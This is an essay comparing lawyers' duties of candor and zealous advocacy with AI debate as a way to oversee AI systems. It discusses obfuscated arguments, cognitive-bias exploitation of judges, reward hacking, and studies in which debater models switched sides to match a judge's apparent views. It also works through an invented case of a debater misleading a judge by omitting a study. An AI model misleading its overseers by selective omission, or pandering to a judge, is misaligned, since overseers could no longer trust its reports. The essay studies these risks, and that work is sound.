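# Lawyers' duty of candor and zealous advocacy as a model for honest AI debaters

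## What do a lawyer's two duties have to do with AI debate?

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI, decides which answer to accept. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed it as a way to train systems that know more than the people who supervise them. The procedure resembles a trial in an adversarial legal system such as that of the United States, where a lawyer for each side argues its case and a judge or jury decides between them.

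Lawyers who argue in court owe two duties. Zealous advocacy means pressing the client's case as forcefully as the law and the rules allow. The duty of candor means not deceiving the court, and it sometimes requires a lawyer to volunteer unwelcome information. The profession has spent more than a century working out how one person can do both. Irving and colleagues wrote no such rules for AI debaters and relied on the opponent to expose misleading statements and on the judge to punish them. The lawyers' rules are an obvious place to look for firmer constraints, though an AI debater has no client, and many questions worth debating have no answer that anyone can verify.

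### How an AI debate runs

In its simplest version the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may coincide.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, so training pushes each of them to maximise its chance of winning.

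The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The two debaters can be copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, as Go programs do. After training, a user needs only the answer from step 2, because the debate exists mainly to produce the training reward.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each turn gives the judge a new fact, and the game stops when one debater has no further reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument that two strong opponents chose to contest, and treats its outcome as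 evidence about all the arguments they left out.

Debate addresses a gap in ordinary training. People can teach some tasks by demonstration, and they can judge others that they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. But in some tasks, the flaws are too subtle for a person to tell a good result from a bad one. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. The agent makes many choices that its instructions don't cover, and even an expert would struggle to check the finished work directly. An equally capable opponent might find a bad choice and show it to the judge.

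The 2018 proposal supports this idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Suppose the judge H is a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning it can do only a modest amount of work on a question q. Alone, the judge can settle only the questions that H(q) answers directly. If one system supplies a supporting argument x, the judge can settle any question for which some x makes H(q, x) come out as yes. If an opponent can reply with y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means Alice needs an argument that survives every reply Bob could make. If the number of turns may grow with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues present it only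 as an analogy.

### The founding premise

The case for debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and a system that trains hard enough to win will end up honest. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as a hypothesis to test in each setting. Their intuition was that a lie has to fit all the facts around it. Suppose two debaters can see a photograph of a cat and the judge cannot. Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who must argue that the animal is a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green above or below the spot, so Bob needs another lie to defend the first.

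Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the digit, but the judge, a simple image classifier, did not. One debater defended the right digit and the other a wrong one, and together they revealed six pixels to the judge. The judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels and 88.9 per cent from six that the debaters had chosen. When the dishonest debater did not have to commit to one wrong digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4 per cent of the time. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them, so the game ruled out false evidence in a way that ordinary language does not.

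Theorists later found a problem with this premise. In an obfuscated argument, a debater easily makes a flawed case, but the opponent cannot find the flaw with any reasonable effort. Li and colleagues show when this happens. Suppose Alice defends a claim on the ground that most published papers support it. If she reports support from two thirds of the papers and the claim is false, she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick one of her supporting papers at random and has at least a one in four chance of catching her. If she reports support from 50 papers out of 99, a single false one overturns the result, and Bob may have to check all 50. Li and colleagues' protocol lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile. Honesty is then provably the best policy, but only for questions that can be broken down into smaller claims without making the argument fragile.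 The proof also treats human judgement as an oracle that returns an answer to each small question, and they say all earlier theory of debate does the same.

Debate does not always lead real judges to the right answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a clear gain, but more than four in ten judgements were still wrong. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

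In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied what else sways a verdict. They had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. Beforehand, they rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for instance by adding length, jargon or fallacies. Some rewrites helped the side accusing the real culprit, and others helped the side accusing an innocent suspect. Verdicts shifted towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average. Everyday rhetoric may well have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge.

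Debate was originally intended as a training method, and there is also early evidence about that use. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one system proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and an AI judge rules. Carro and colleagues credit this work with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task properly) compared with standard training on AI feedback. They still consider exploitation of the judge an open problem.

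### The same game in a courtroom

An adversary trial has the same parts as an AI debate. A court faces a question, such as whether a driver caused an accident. A lawyer for each side takes turns presenting evidence and argument for that side's answer, and each may attack what the other has offered. The judge or jury decides, and what one side wins the other loses. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) also make this comparison in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, writing that in both procedures the parties try to persuade somebody who was not there and does not know what happened.

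The legal profession's reason for the arrangement is similar to the AI researchers'. An older lawyers' code, which the University of Houston Law Center reproduces in *Duty of the Lawyer to a Client*, describes adversary presentation as a remedy for the "natural human tendency to judge too swiftly" by what is familiar. Two prepared opponents keep the question open until the court has heard it.

The biggest difference is that a lawyer's side comes with the client, while Irving and colleagues let their debaters choose what to argue, and even agree with each other. They counted this as a safety advantage over legal argument because no debater is forced to lie. Experimenters have mostly dropped that freedom. Carro and colleagues' 2026 study gave one debater the true statement and the other the false one, and the digit experiment also decided beforehand which debater would lie. An AI debater in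 a typical experiment must therefore defend an assigned side whatever it believes, which makes it more like a lawyer than the original proposal intended.

A lawyer who wins with a shabby trick has won one case, but when an AI debater wins with the same trick in training, the reward makes that trick more likely in every later debate.

### Two duties

The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adopt with their own changes. In the preamble, as the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Preamble* gives it, an advocate "zealously asserts the client's position under the rules of the adversary system." The comment to Rule 3.3, on candor, describes an obligation to present the client's case "with persuasive force." The law blog Litigation and Trial (2014) reports that the ABA's 1908 canons called for "warm zeal", and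 quotes Sylvia Stevens of the Oregon Bar, who observed that no current Model Rule requires zealous representation. The rules require competence and diligence, while the word "zeal" survives in the preamble and in a comment. Lawyers still use the word, and it fairly describes what the system expects of them, which is to present one side's case as well as they lawfully can.

The duty of candor limits the duty to be persuasive, according to the comment to Rule 3.3, which the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal* reproduces and the District Court of the Virgin Islands' *Legal Writing & Effective Responsibility* gives in the ABA's 2018 wording. An advocate need not explain the law impartially or vouch for the evidence, which means offering their own belief or reputation as a reason to accept it. But an advocate may not let the court be misled by statements or evidence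 they know to be false. This standard requires actual knowledge, though others may infer it from the circumstances. Lawyers must also occasionally volunteer information that hurts their case. If opposing counsel misses a controlling decision that goes directly against the client, the lawyer must cite it, a requirement that ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* admits may seem counterintuitive to some readers.

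The two duties are compatible because a lawyer has an opponent. According to the same comment, an advocate is ordinarily responsible for presenting only one side because the opposing party is expected to present the other. The duty of candor covers some of the problems that the opponent cannot be expected to correct.

### Questions without an answer key

The comparison with lawyers weakens when the debate is about what somebody ought to do. The answer to a value question depends on what matters and how much, as well as on facts, and most policy questions contain a value question. The experiments with digits and detective stories had known correct answers, so researchers could count how often the judge found them. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Sandra Wachter, a scholar of ethics and law, objected that the early tests had clearly right or wrong answers,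 while many real questions do not. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has outlined how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. The outline covers conceptual and empirical questions about AI research but leaves out questions that involve value judgements.

Some contested questions have a right answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 assess factual claims, and their prior beliefs could get in the way of the right answer. On a value question, a judge's prior commitments are partly an obstacle, but they are also part of the basis for the decision. Irving and colleagues raised this difficulty in 2018, when they asked whether debate could move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. They conceded that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs but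 doubt that it works for moral questions.

The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell whether a judge is following its prior beliefs or the better case. They ran debates on 145 subjective questions, including many moral dilemmas, with an AI model as judge. Across repeated debates on the same question, with different debaters and both sides argued, the judge picked the same answer about 85 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs explain much of this consistency, but it is also possible that one side had the better case on many of these dilemmas. Without an answer key, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

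Court judges make value judgements too, but the law supplies much of the standard they apply, and lawyers argue about which legal premises fit the case. A person judging a policy debate usually has no statute that sets how much weight to give fairness against traffic.

In an invented example, a city is considering whether to charge drivers to enter its centre, and two AI debaters argue the question before a human judge. Three studies are relevant to the question.

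| Study (invented) | Finding | Debater for the charge | Debater against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Traffic is down 18 per cent after one year | Knows it | Knows it |
| B | Traffic is down only 6 per cent after three years | Knows it | Has not found it |
| C | Poorer drivers pay 2.1 per cent of their income, others 0.4 per cent | Knows it | Knows it |

Some of the dispute is factual. If Studies A and B are both sound, two thirds of the early fall in traffic had disappeared by the third year, and a judge who hears only about Study A will expect too much of the charge. The debater for the charge can cite the 18 per cent without saying anything false. Its opponent has no lie to refute and does not know that anything was left out. The founding premise does not protect the judge here, because it concerns lies.

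The rest of the dispute would remain even if everyone had read everything. Poorer drivers would give up about five times as large a share of their income as other drivers. Two judges could accept every figure in the table and still vote differently on whether a lasting 6 per cent cut in traffic justifies that. When the disagreement is over how much weight to give the facts, a lie is no harder to defend than the truth.

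Also, when asked outside the debate, the debater for the charge says it would vote against the charge. This would be ordinary for a trial lawyer, since the rules do not require an advocate to believe in the client's case. The judge in the city's debate currently does not know about Study B or the debater's answer.

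## Why may a lawyer argue a case without believing in it, and may an AI debater?

In the city's debate about a traffic charge, one debater argues for a policy it would vote against. Lawyers have had to explain for more than 250 years why they may argue for something they don't believe. Some of their explanations depend on a lawyer's duty to a client, but an AI debater has no client. Others depend on how two opposing advocates help a judge, and those might apply to an AI debater too.

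### Defences of the one-sided advocate

In his *Life of Johnson*, James Boswell recalls a conversation from 1768, when he was a young Scottish lawyer. He asked his friend Samuel Johnson what he thought of supporting a cause one knows to be bad. Johnson replied that a lawyer does not know whether a cause is good or bad until the judge decides. An argument that fails to convince the lawyer may convince the judge, and then the lawyer was wrong and the judge right. Boswell then asked whether pretending to have feelings and opinions harms a person's honesty. Johnson thought it did not, because everybody knows that lawyers are paid to show warmth for their clients, so nobody is deceived. He also did not expect lawyers to carry the pretense into ordinary life, any more than a man paid to tumble on his hands would keep doing so when he should walk.

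Henry Brougham relied on loyalty instead. In 1820 George IV's ministers introduced a bill to end the king's marriage to Queen Caroline on the ground of adultery. Brougham, defending her in the House of Lords, declared that an advocate "knows but one person in all the world", the client, and must save that client even if this harmed others. He was also threatening to reveal that the king had once secretly married a Catholic, which endangered the king's right to the throne. The ministers dropped the bill.

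In a 1958 report for the ABA and the Association of American Law Schools, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller and the lawyer John Randall explained why a lawyer may argue a case without believing in it. They described what happens when a judge has to work out both sides of a dispute alone. Early in the inquiry, the judge sees a familiar pattern and labels the case, then notices the evidence that fits the label more than the evidence that doesn't. Their remedy is to have two advocates, as in the older lawyers' code, which warned against judging too swiftly. But they also wrote that advocates fail in their role when the wish to win leads them to "muddy the headwaters of decision."

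Monroe Freedman, a law professor who wrote about criminal defence from the 1960s, argued that lawyers cannot defend clients properly without knowing everything the clients know, and that clients will tell everything only to someone who will not use it against them. He also thought this arrangement respected human dignity, because it gives a person facing the power of the state one ally, guilty or not. A lawyer who insisted on judging the client first would take that ally away.

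The profession's codes made this partisanship a duty and later softened the language. Canon 15 of 1908 called for "warm zeal" but also required lawyers to obey their own conscience and not the client's. The ABA's Model Code of 1969 gave zeal more prominence, with a canon that lawyers should represent clients zealously within the bounds of the law. The Model Rules of 1983 mention zeal only in the preamble and in a comment to Rule 1.3, on diligence. The comment adds that a lawyer need not press for every advantage a client could gain.

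### The critics

Luban, in *Misplaced Fidelity*, traces the academic study of legal ethics to a handful of papers from the 1970s and early 1980s, most of them by moral philosophers who could not reconcile the lawyer's one-sidedness with impartial morality. These philosophers criticized what scholars call the standard conception of the lawyer's role, which has three elements. Partisanship means doing everything the law allows for the client, and neutrality means doing so whatever the lawyer thinks of the client's aims. Non-accountability means that nobody may blame the lawyer for those aims or for the lawful means used to reach them.

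Richard Wasserstrom, a philosopher and lawyer, argued in 1975 that this role puts lawyers in a simplified moral world, where they can ignore considerations that would matter to anyone else. He thought the simplification was probably justified in criminal defence but doubted that it was justified elsewhere. He also doubted that people can set such a role aside outside work. Johnson, comparing lawyers to tumblers, had assumed they could.

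David Luban's 1983 essay "The Adversary System Excuse" criticizes lawyers who defend a harmful act by saying the adversary system calls for it. Luban examined the usual arguments for adversary trials, such as that they find the truth and protect people's rights, and found them weak outside criminal defence. Nobody had shown that two partisans, each trying to hide unfavourable evidence, uncover the truth more often than the investigating judges of continental Europe. The remaining argument was that the system does about as well as the alternatives and would be disruptive to replace. That may be reason enough to keep it, but Luban thought it far too weak to excuse a serious wrong, because an excuse based on an institution can be only as strong as the argument for having that institution.

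William Simon, another legal scholar, proposed replacing the standard conception. In his 1998 book *The Practice of Justice*, he argues that lawyers should use their own judgement and take the steps that seem likely to promote justice in the circumstances.

In *A Modern Legal Ethics*, Markovits (2008) defends the partisan lawyer but accepts that the role requires acts that would be plainly immoral for ordinary people, writing that "lawyers lie and cheat." According to Zipursky (2010), who reviewed the book for the Yale Law Journal, Markovits rejects the usual defence that vigorous partisanship produces more justice overall than any other system. His own defence is political, arguing that a lawyer who speaks for clients without judging them gives the losing side a reason to accept the result. He doubts that modern lawyers can still do this with integrity, because the close-knit profession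 that once sustained the role has broken up.

### Does a role change what the act is?

Arthur Applbaum, a professor of ethics at Harvard, suggested in a 1995 article about the executioner of Paris that lawyers are serial liars, since they repeatedly try to make others believe claims, or accept arguments, that they themselves think are false. Lawyers objected that he had misdescribed their work, which is zealous advocacy. In *Are Lawyers Liars?*, Applbaum (1998) replied that the lawyers were the ones misdescribing it.

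The lawyers' objection has support in philosophy. John Rawls and John Searle distinguished rules that regulate things people would do anyway, as traffic rules regulate driving, from rules that create the activity they govern. Without the rules of baseball, nobody could steal a base, only run across a field. In Searle's formula, one thing counts as another in a certain context, as a piece of paper counts as money. On this view, a one-sided speech in court counts as advocacy, and an outsider who calls it lying makes the same mistake as someone who calls a stolen base theft.

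Applbaum answers that a new description of an act does not make the old one false. A baseball runner who steals a base takes nobody's property, so the act was never theft. But people deceived one another long before there were courts, and a lawyer who leads a jury to believe something the lawyer thinks is false is both advocating and deceiving. Applbaum notes that even Searle never denied that someone could describe a trial without mentioning its rules, and only thought the description would be inadequate. Applbaum's notes also mention the strappado, a torture practised in Florence, which was still torture even though it had rules and victims could apparently protest if the torturer hoisted them too high.

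In the publisher's summary of Applbaum's *Ethics for Adversaries*, the executioner Charles-Henri Sanson put people to death for Louis XVI, then Louis himself, and then each defeated faction of the Revolution, all with the same professional detachment. If a role could change the moral character of an act, Sanson would have had nothing to justify under any of those governments. Applbaum concludes that institutions and their roles ordinarily cannot make it permissible to do what would otherwise be wrong. The first generation of scholars in the field tended to agree with him, according to an essay on Jotwell, a website where law professors review one another's work.

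Model Rule 8.4(c) already bans conduct involving "dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation," but Applbaum argues that the detailed rules redefine those words before banning anything. In negotiation, a lawyer may misstate how much a client would accept, because by convention this does not count as a statement of material fact. Lawyers may not offer evidence they know to be false, but they may offer evidence they reasonably believe to be false. The rules also define fraud to exclude merely failing to tell someone relevant information. Applbaum's point is that lawyers who are not liars under the profession's definition might still be liars in the ordinary sense. The ABA has since closed some of the gaps, for example by removing the word "material" from the rule on false statements to a court.

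Applbaum's argument is convincing against any defence that depends on the name of the role. Johnson's remark that everybody knows the lawyer is putting on a show is a different kind of defence, because it depends on what the listener believes. Actors, for example, say false things without lying to anyone. Applbaum accepts that making people believe false things in art or play is harmless when it does not influence what they choose to do, but a lawyer is trying to influence a verdict. He also raises a good question about the conventions of negotiation, which is why anyone makes these statements if everybody discounts them.

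A judge can check the steps of an argument without relying on the person who makes it. "No witness saw the defendant at the house" is just as strong from a lawyer who privately thinks the client guilty as from one who doesn't, but "I promise you he was never there" works only if the jury trusts the speaker. Applbaum's accusation therefore fits persuasion that depends on a false belief about the speaker's sincerity, but it fits ordinary argument much less well. Researchers could measure this difference with AI debaters by showing the same transcript to two groups of judges and telling only one group that the debaters were assigned their sides. If the verdicts differ, some of the persuasion came from a mistaken belief about what the debaters think.

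### The defences that need no client

The table sorts the defences by whether they need a client.

| Defence | Who gave it | Needs a client? | For an AI debater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advocate owes loyalty to the client alone | Brougham | Yes | Fails |
| People need an ally they can trust with everything | Freedman | Yes | Fails |
| Losers accept a verdict more easily when someone has spoken for them | Markovits | Yes | Mostly fails |
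| The judge decides which cause is good | Johnson | No | Depends on the judge |
| Everybody knows the advocate is playing a part | Johnson | No | Holds if the judge knows that somebody assigned the sides |
| Two advocates stop the judge from deciding too soon | Fuller and Randall | No | Holds if the two are about equally able and informed |

Neither Brougham's defence nor Freedman's applies at all to the debater arguing against the traffic charge, because it has no confidences to keep and nobody's liberty depends on its loyalty. Markovits's defence might apply in a small way. If the city adopts the charge, drivers may accept it more readily because someone presented their objections well. But the drivers did not choose the debater and cannot instruct or dismiss it, so it describes their views more than it represents the drivers.

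Johnson's deference to the judge suits a courtroom better than an AI debate. A court's ruling settles whether a cause is legally good, and the judge knows the law about as well as the lawyers do. AI debate is meant for cases where the debaters know more than the judge. A debater that has read every traffic study might have good reason to think its own side is wrong, and deferring to the judge on that would be false modesty. Johnson's defence works better for the value part of the question. The city's judge decides how to weigh a lasting fall in traffic against a burden on poorer drivers, and reading more studies gives a debater no special authority on that.

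Fuller and Randall's defence applies best to AI debaters because it rests on how advocacy helps the judge. But it requires an opponent who can bring out the other interpretation. The opponent in the city's debate has not found Study B, so the judge hears only one side on that point.

Whether the surviving defences are enough depends on how much they have to excuse. Luban's lawyers need a strong justification because they do serious things, such as humiliating a truthful witness or pressing an unjust suit. A debater that argues for a conclusion it doesn't hold, before a judge who knows the conclusion was assigned, does hardly anything that needs excusing. A modest benefit to the judge is enough to permit this, though it would not excuse hiding Study B.

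Luban's fallback, that the adversary system already exists and would be hard to replace, doesn't apply to AI debate either, because AI debate has no centuries of practice behind it and its designers can change the rules whenever they like. They probably should not follow Simon and have debaters argue only for what they consider just. Such a debater would be making the decision itself, and people set up debates because they can't yet check an AI's judgement.

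### Why lawyers may not say what they believe

Lawyers may argue a case without believing in it, but they may not tell the court at trial what they personally believe about it. Model Rule 3.4(e) forbids them to state a personal opinion on the justness of a cause, the credibility of a witness, or the guilt or innocence of an accused. It also forbids them to claim personal knowledge of the disputed facts, unless they are testifying as witnesses. Canon 15 contained a similar ban in 1908.

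Ethical Consideration 7-24 of the older code, which the University of Houston Law Center reproduces, explains the ban on lawyers stating their personal opinions. A lawyer who gave an opinion about facts would be giving evidence without taking an oath. If lawyers could give opinions on other matters, a lawyer's silence could count against the client.

Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 trial lawyers believe in their client's cause. If the rules allow endorsements and everyone is honest, those 60 endorse and the other 40 say nothing. Juries soon learn that silence means a lawyer doesn't believe in the case, so the 40 are in effect testifying against their own clients. They will be tempted to endorse too, and if they do, they will have lied and juries will learn nothing from an endorsement. Banning endorsements by all 100 prevents this, because juries then can't infer a lawyer's belief from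 silence.

English lawyers saw the problem in 1856, at the trial of William Palmer, a doctor accused of poisoning a friend. Palmer's counsel told the jury that he was personally convinced of his client's innocence. The Attorney General, who was prosecuting, asked what Palmer's counsel would think if the Attorney General told the jury his own conviction in reply.

The ban on stating personal beliefs does not stop a lawyer from arguing hard. Ethical Consideration 7-24 lets a lawyer argue for any conclusion "on his analysis of the evidence," including that a witness lied. A lawyer may say "She was two streets away and it was dark, so she could not have seen his face," because the jury can check that argument, but not "I have met her and I don't believe her," which asks the jury to trust the lawyer.

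Courts have had trouble applying this distinction. Grant (2019), a federal prosecutor, complains in *Criminal Law—Mirroring the Trial* that appeals courts overturn convictions over a few badly chosen words in a closing speech, and that some jurisdictions stop lawyers from discussing a witness's credibility at all, even when the whole case depends on it. He would keep the core of the ban, which is that prosecutors must never hint that they know facts the jury hasn't seen that prove the defendant guilty. But he thinks phrases such as "I believe" are harmless when the lawyer is only arguing from the evidence, since everybody already assumes that the prosecutor thinks the defendant is guilty.

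Grant's point counts against letting AI debaters state their beliefs. "I believe" is harmless from a prosecutor because it gives the jury no new information. But an AI debater has often read far more than the judge, so its stated belief suggests that there is evidence the judge has not seen, and Grant would still ban vouching of that kind.

Under Model Rule 1.2(b), representing a client is not an endorsement of the client's views. *Trust Me*, an essay in the Michigan Technology Law Review, calls this an odd rule because it regulates nothing that a lawyer does and only tells other people how not to interpret it. The rule works, as far as it does, because most people already know what lawyers are for. People have had much less time to learn what an AI debater is for, so whoever runs a debate has to tell the judge.

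### What developers let their models argue

The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI have each published rules that bear on arguing a side, though neither wrote them for debate before a judge. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and its standard of honesty is higher than the one most people set for themselves. Claude should not tell even white lies, or create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis.

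Arguing one side requires selective emphasis, so a rule against selective emphasis would seem to forbid advocacy. Anthropic avoids this problem by distinguishing sincere assertions from performative ones. A sincere assertion is a genuine first-person claim that something is true. A performative assertion is one that both parties know does not directly express the speaker's own view. A model that writes a persuasive essay at a user's request is therefore not lying, though it might add a note that the essay doesn't reflect its considered view.

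This is Johnson's second defence again, and Applbaum's argument doesn't defeat it, because the exemption depends on what both parties know, not on what they call the activity. But this condition is harder to meet in a debate. A user who requests a persuasive essay is its first reader and knows what it is. In a debate, the researcher makes the request, but the debater tries to persuade the judge. If nobody tells the judge that the sides were assigned, the debater's conclusion is not performative under Anthropic's definition.

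A judge who knows the debater was assigned a side will understand that "The city should adopt the charge" is an assigned conclusion. But the judge has no reason to treat "Traffic fell by 18 per cent" as part of a performance, and will take it at face value as a report about the world. Factual claims like this most need a rule, and the exemption for persuasive essays gives little guidance on them.

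Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a model should by default give a balanced account of a contested question, but it should generally agree to present a view from any point on the spectrum of opinion when asked. In one example, a user wants an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, and the approved answer makes the argument without a warning. When a user asks why Stalin was a good leader, the approved answer also makes the argument, but mentions the millions of deaths in its opening sentence. The Spec doesn't explain where the line between the two cases falls. It also bars a model from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including by leaving out viewpoints. Arguing an assigned side doesn't break this rule, because the side is not the model's own agenda. OpenAI revised the Spec in August 2026, and the list of changes in OpenAI's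 *Model Release Notes* (2026) does not mention requests to argue a side.

The companies differ more over how a model should answer when asked for its own opinion. Anthropic's models may decline to share an opinion, and should do so by default on hot-button political issues. But they may not misstate their opinion, and giving a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy counts as a breach of honesty. OpenAI's examples are looser. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, one approved reply is that it has no opinions on it. When a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, the approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin.

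A coin flip lets a language model avoid a loaded question, but it may misrepresent the model's opinions. When Carro and colleagues put moral and opinion questions to four models for their 2025 study, the models gave almost the same answers each time. On a measure of inconsistency where 0 means identical answers and about 1.1 is the maximum, the four averaged between 0.01 and 0.02. Whether such stable preferences count as beliefs is disputed, but a model that has them cannot accurately say that it has no leaning. A debater can avoid this inaccuracy by declining to answer. Both companies' documents also describe what the developer wants its models to do, not what they reliably do, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target in this sense.

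### Does a debater's belief show?

The rules for lawyers assume that a good advocate can argue either side. Carro and colleagues tested something close to this with AI models. They collected 300 subjective questions, including 250 moral scenarios and 50 contentious questions of opinion, such as whether advanced AI threatens humanity. They asked each of four models (GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) every question five times and took the model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model changed its answer, which left 145.

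Next, the models debated one another in pairs. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner. The instructions made winning the primary objective, barred debaters from conceding, and included no duty of candor.

Before some of the debates, the researchers described a judge whose outlook clashed with a model's measured belief, then let the model choose its side. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but rarely switched when given no description of the judge. Johnson's lawyer, by contrast, takes whatever case a client brings. When a debater picks its own side, as Zachary Kenton and colleagues have also allowed in experiments, the judge may take the choice as a sign of sincerity. The switching suggests that the judge should be careful about drawing that conclusion.

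Carro and colleagues measured how persuasive the debaters were with the Elo system used in chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. When the two sides took turns, GPT-o3 scored about 108 and GPT-4o about −60, which predicts that GPT-o3 wins about 72 per cent of their debates. The researchers then rated each model as two separate players, one arguing for its stated belief and one arguing against it. When both sides spoke at once, all four models rated higher when they argued for what they had said they believed.

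The researchers then gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments that one model had written on the same question, one for its belief and one against, without revealing which was which. GPT-5 tended to prefer the arguments against the model's belief. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and they cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. The models therefore won more often with the arguments that GPT-5 tended to rate lower.

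Carro and colleagues take the first result as support for the founding premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They suggest that arguing against one's own beliefs takes more effort and produces more elaborate text, as lying seems to do in people. They warn, though, that the comparison may not hold.

A simpler explanation is that the judge agreed with the debaters before the debate began. Some of the questions were easy, such as whether a judge should take a bribe or whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications he doesn't have. All four debaters probably gave the same answer to these, and the judge, a language model that had gone through similar training, probably did too. The side that matched the debater's belief would then also be the side the judge already favoured, and often the better side, so it would win whether or not belief makes anyone more persuasive. This would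 also explain why better-rated arguments lost, if the verdict depended more on the judge's opinion of the answer than on the quality of the case.

The judge also picked the same answer in about 85 per cent of the debates on a question, which suggests the same thing. If it had tossed a coin for each of 24 verdicts, it would have sided with its more frequent answer only about 58 per cent of the time. With a single adviser and no opponent, the figure was 78 per cent. Fuller and Randall might have found this encouraging, because a lone adviser could sway the judge from its usual answer more often than a debater who faced an opponent. To tell whether the debaters' beliefs or the judge's own leaning decided the debates, researchers would need debates between models that hold opposite beliefs, with a judge who has no strong view.

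The study has other limits, most of which the researchers state. They used no human judges, and the judging model was only somewhat weaker than the debaters, whereas debate is meant for much larger gaps in ability. They call their measure of belief relatively weak. When debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won far more often than chance in all but one pairing, an advantage unrelated to belief or the merits of the case.

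If belief does make a debater more persuasive, this is a problem for value questions in a way it isn't for factual ones. On a factual question, a well-informed debater's belief is more likely than not to be true, so an advantage for sincere debaters helps the judge reach the truth. On a question about fairness and traffic, a model's leaning comes largely from how its developer trained it. Suppose the city uses two copies of a model that leans against the charge. The copy arguing against the charge would have an advantage, and the same would happen in every other city that used the model.

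### Should the judge learn how the debater would vote?

There are reasons to tell the city's judge that the debater arguing for the charge would vote against it. The debater has read all three studies, so its vote could be useful as a well-informed opinion. Concealing that vote also seems like the kind of thing Applbaum criticized.

But the vote is a poor substitute for the reason behind it. If the debater would vote no because of the three-year figures in Study B, the judge needs the study, and the vote alone would only be a puzzling hint. If the reason is the burden on poorer drivers, the judge already knows about that burden from Study C. The vote would add only how much weight one model gives it, which is for the judge to decide.

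Training makes a debater's disclosure of its own view less reliable. If judges trust debaters that support their own side, training to win will teach debaters to say "I would vote for this myself" whether or not it is true. The 40 lawyers who didn't believe in their clients' causes at least had their consciences and the risk of losing their licences as reasons to be honest. If both debaters are copies of one model, reporting their votes also amounts to telling the judge the model's own answer, which the judge could get by asking the model without holding a debate.

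So the lawyers' rule fits AI debaters, with two adjustments. The judge should know from the start that the sides were assigned, because the public does not yet understand AI debaters as it understands lawyers. And the researchers running the debate should privately ask each debater how it would vote, and keep the answers from the judge and out of the training reward. Over many debates, they can then check whether the side the model favours wins more often than it should. If the judge asks the debater arguing for the charge how it would vote, it should decline in the same words its opponent would use, and must not claim to support the charge.

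## What is an advocate forbidden to say?

A debater that declines to reveal its vote tells the judge nothing false. But the debater for the traffic charge would be lying if it told the judge that the 18 per cent fall in traffic had lasted, when it knew from Study B that two thirds of the fall had disappeared by the third year. A lawyer who did something similar in court would break Model Rule 3.3, which bans knowingly false statements and sets out what a lawyer must do after discovering a falsehood.

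### The rule, clause by clause

The Nebraska Judicial Branch's text of Rule 3.3(a)(1) forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to the court. It also requires lawyers to correct their earlier false statements of material fact or law. "Material" roughly means important enough to affect the decision, and it limits only the duty to correct. A lawyer may not lie even about the colour of a car, but need not correct an accidental mistake about it unless the colour could affect the decision. False statements of law include telling the court that a decision is binding when a higher court has overruled it, and citing a decision that doesn't exist.

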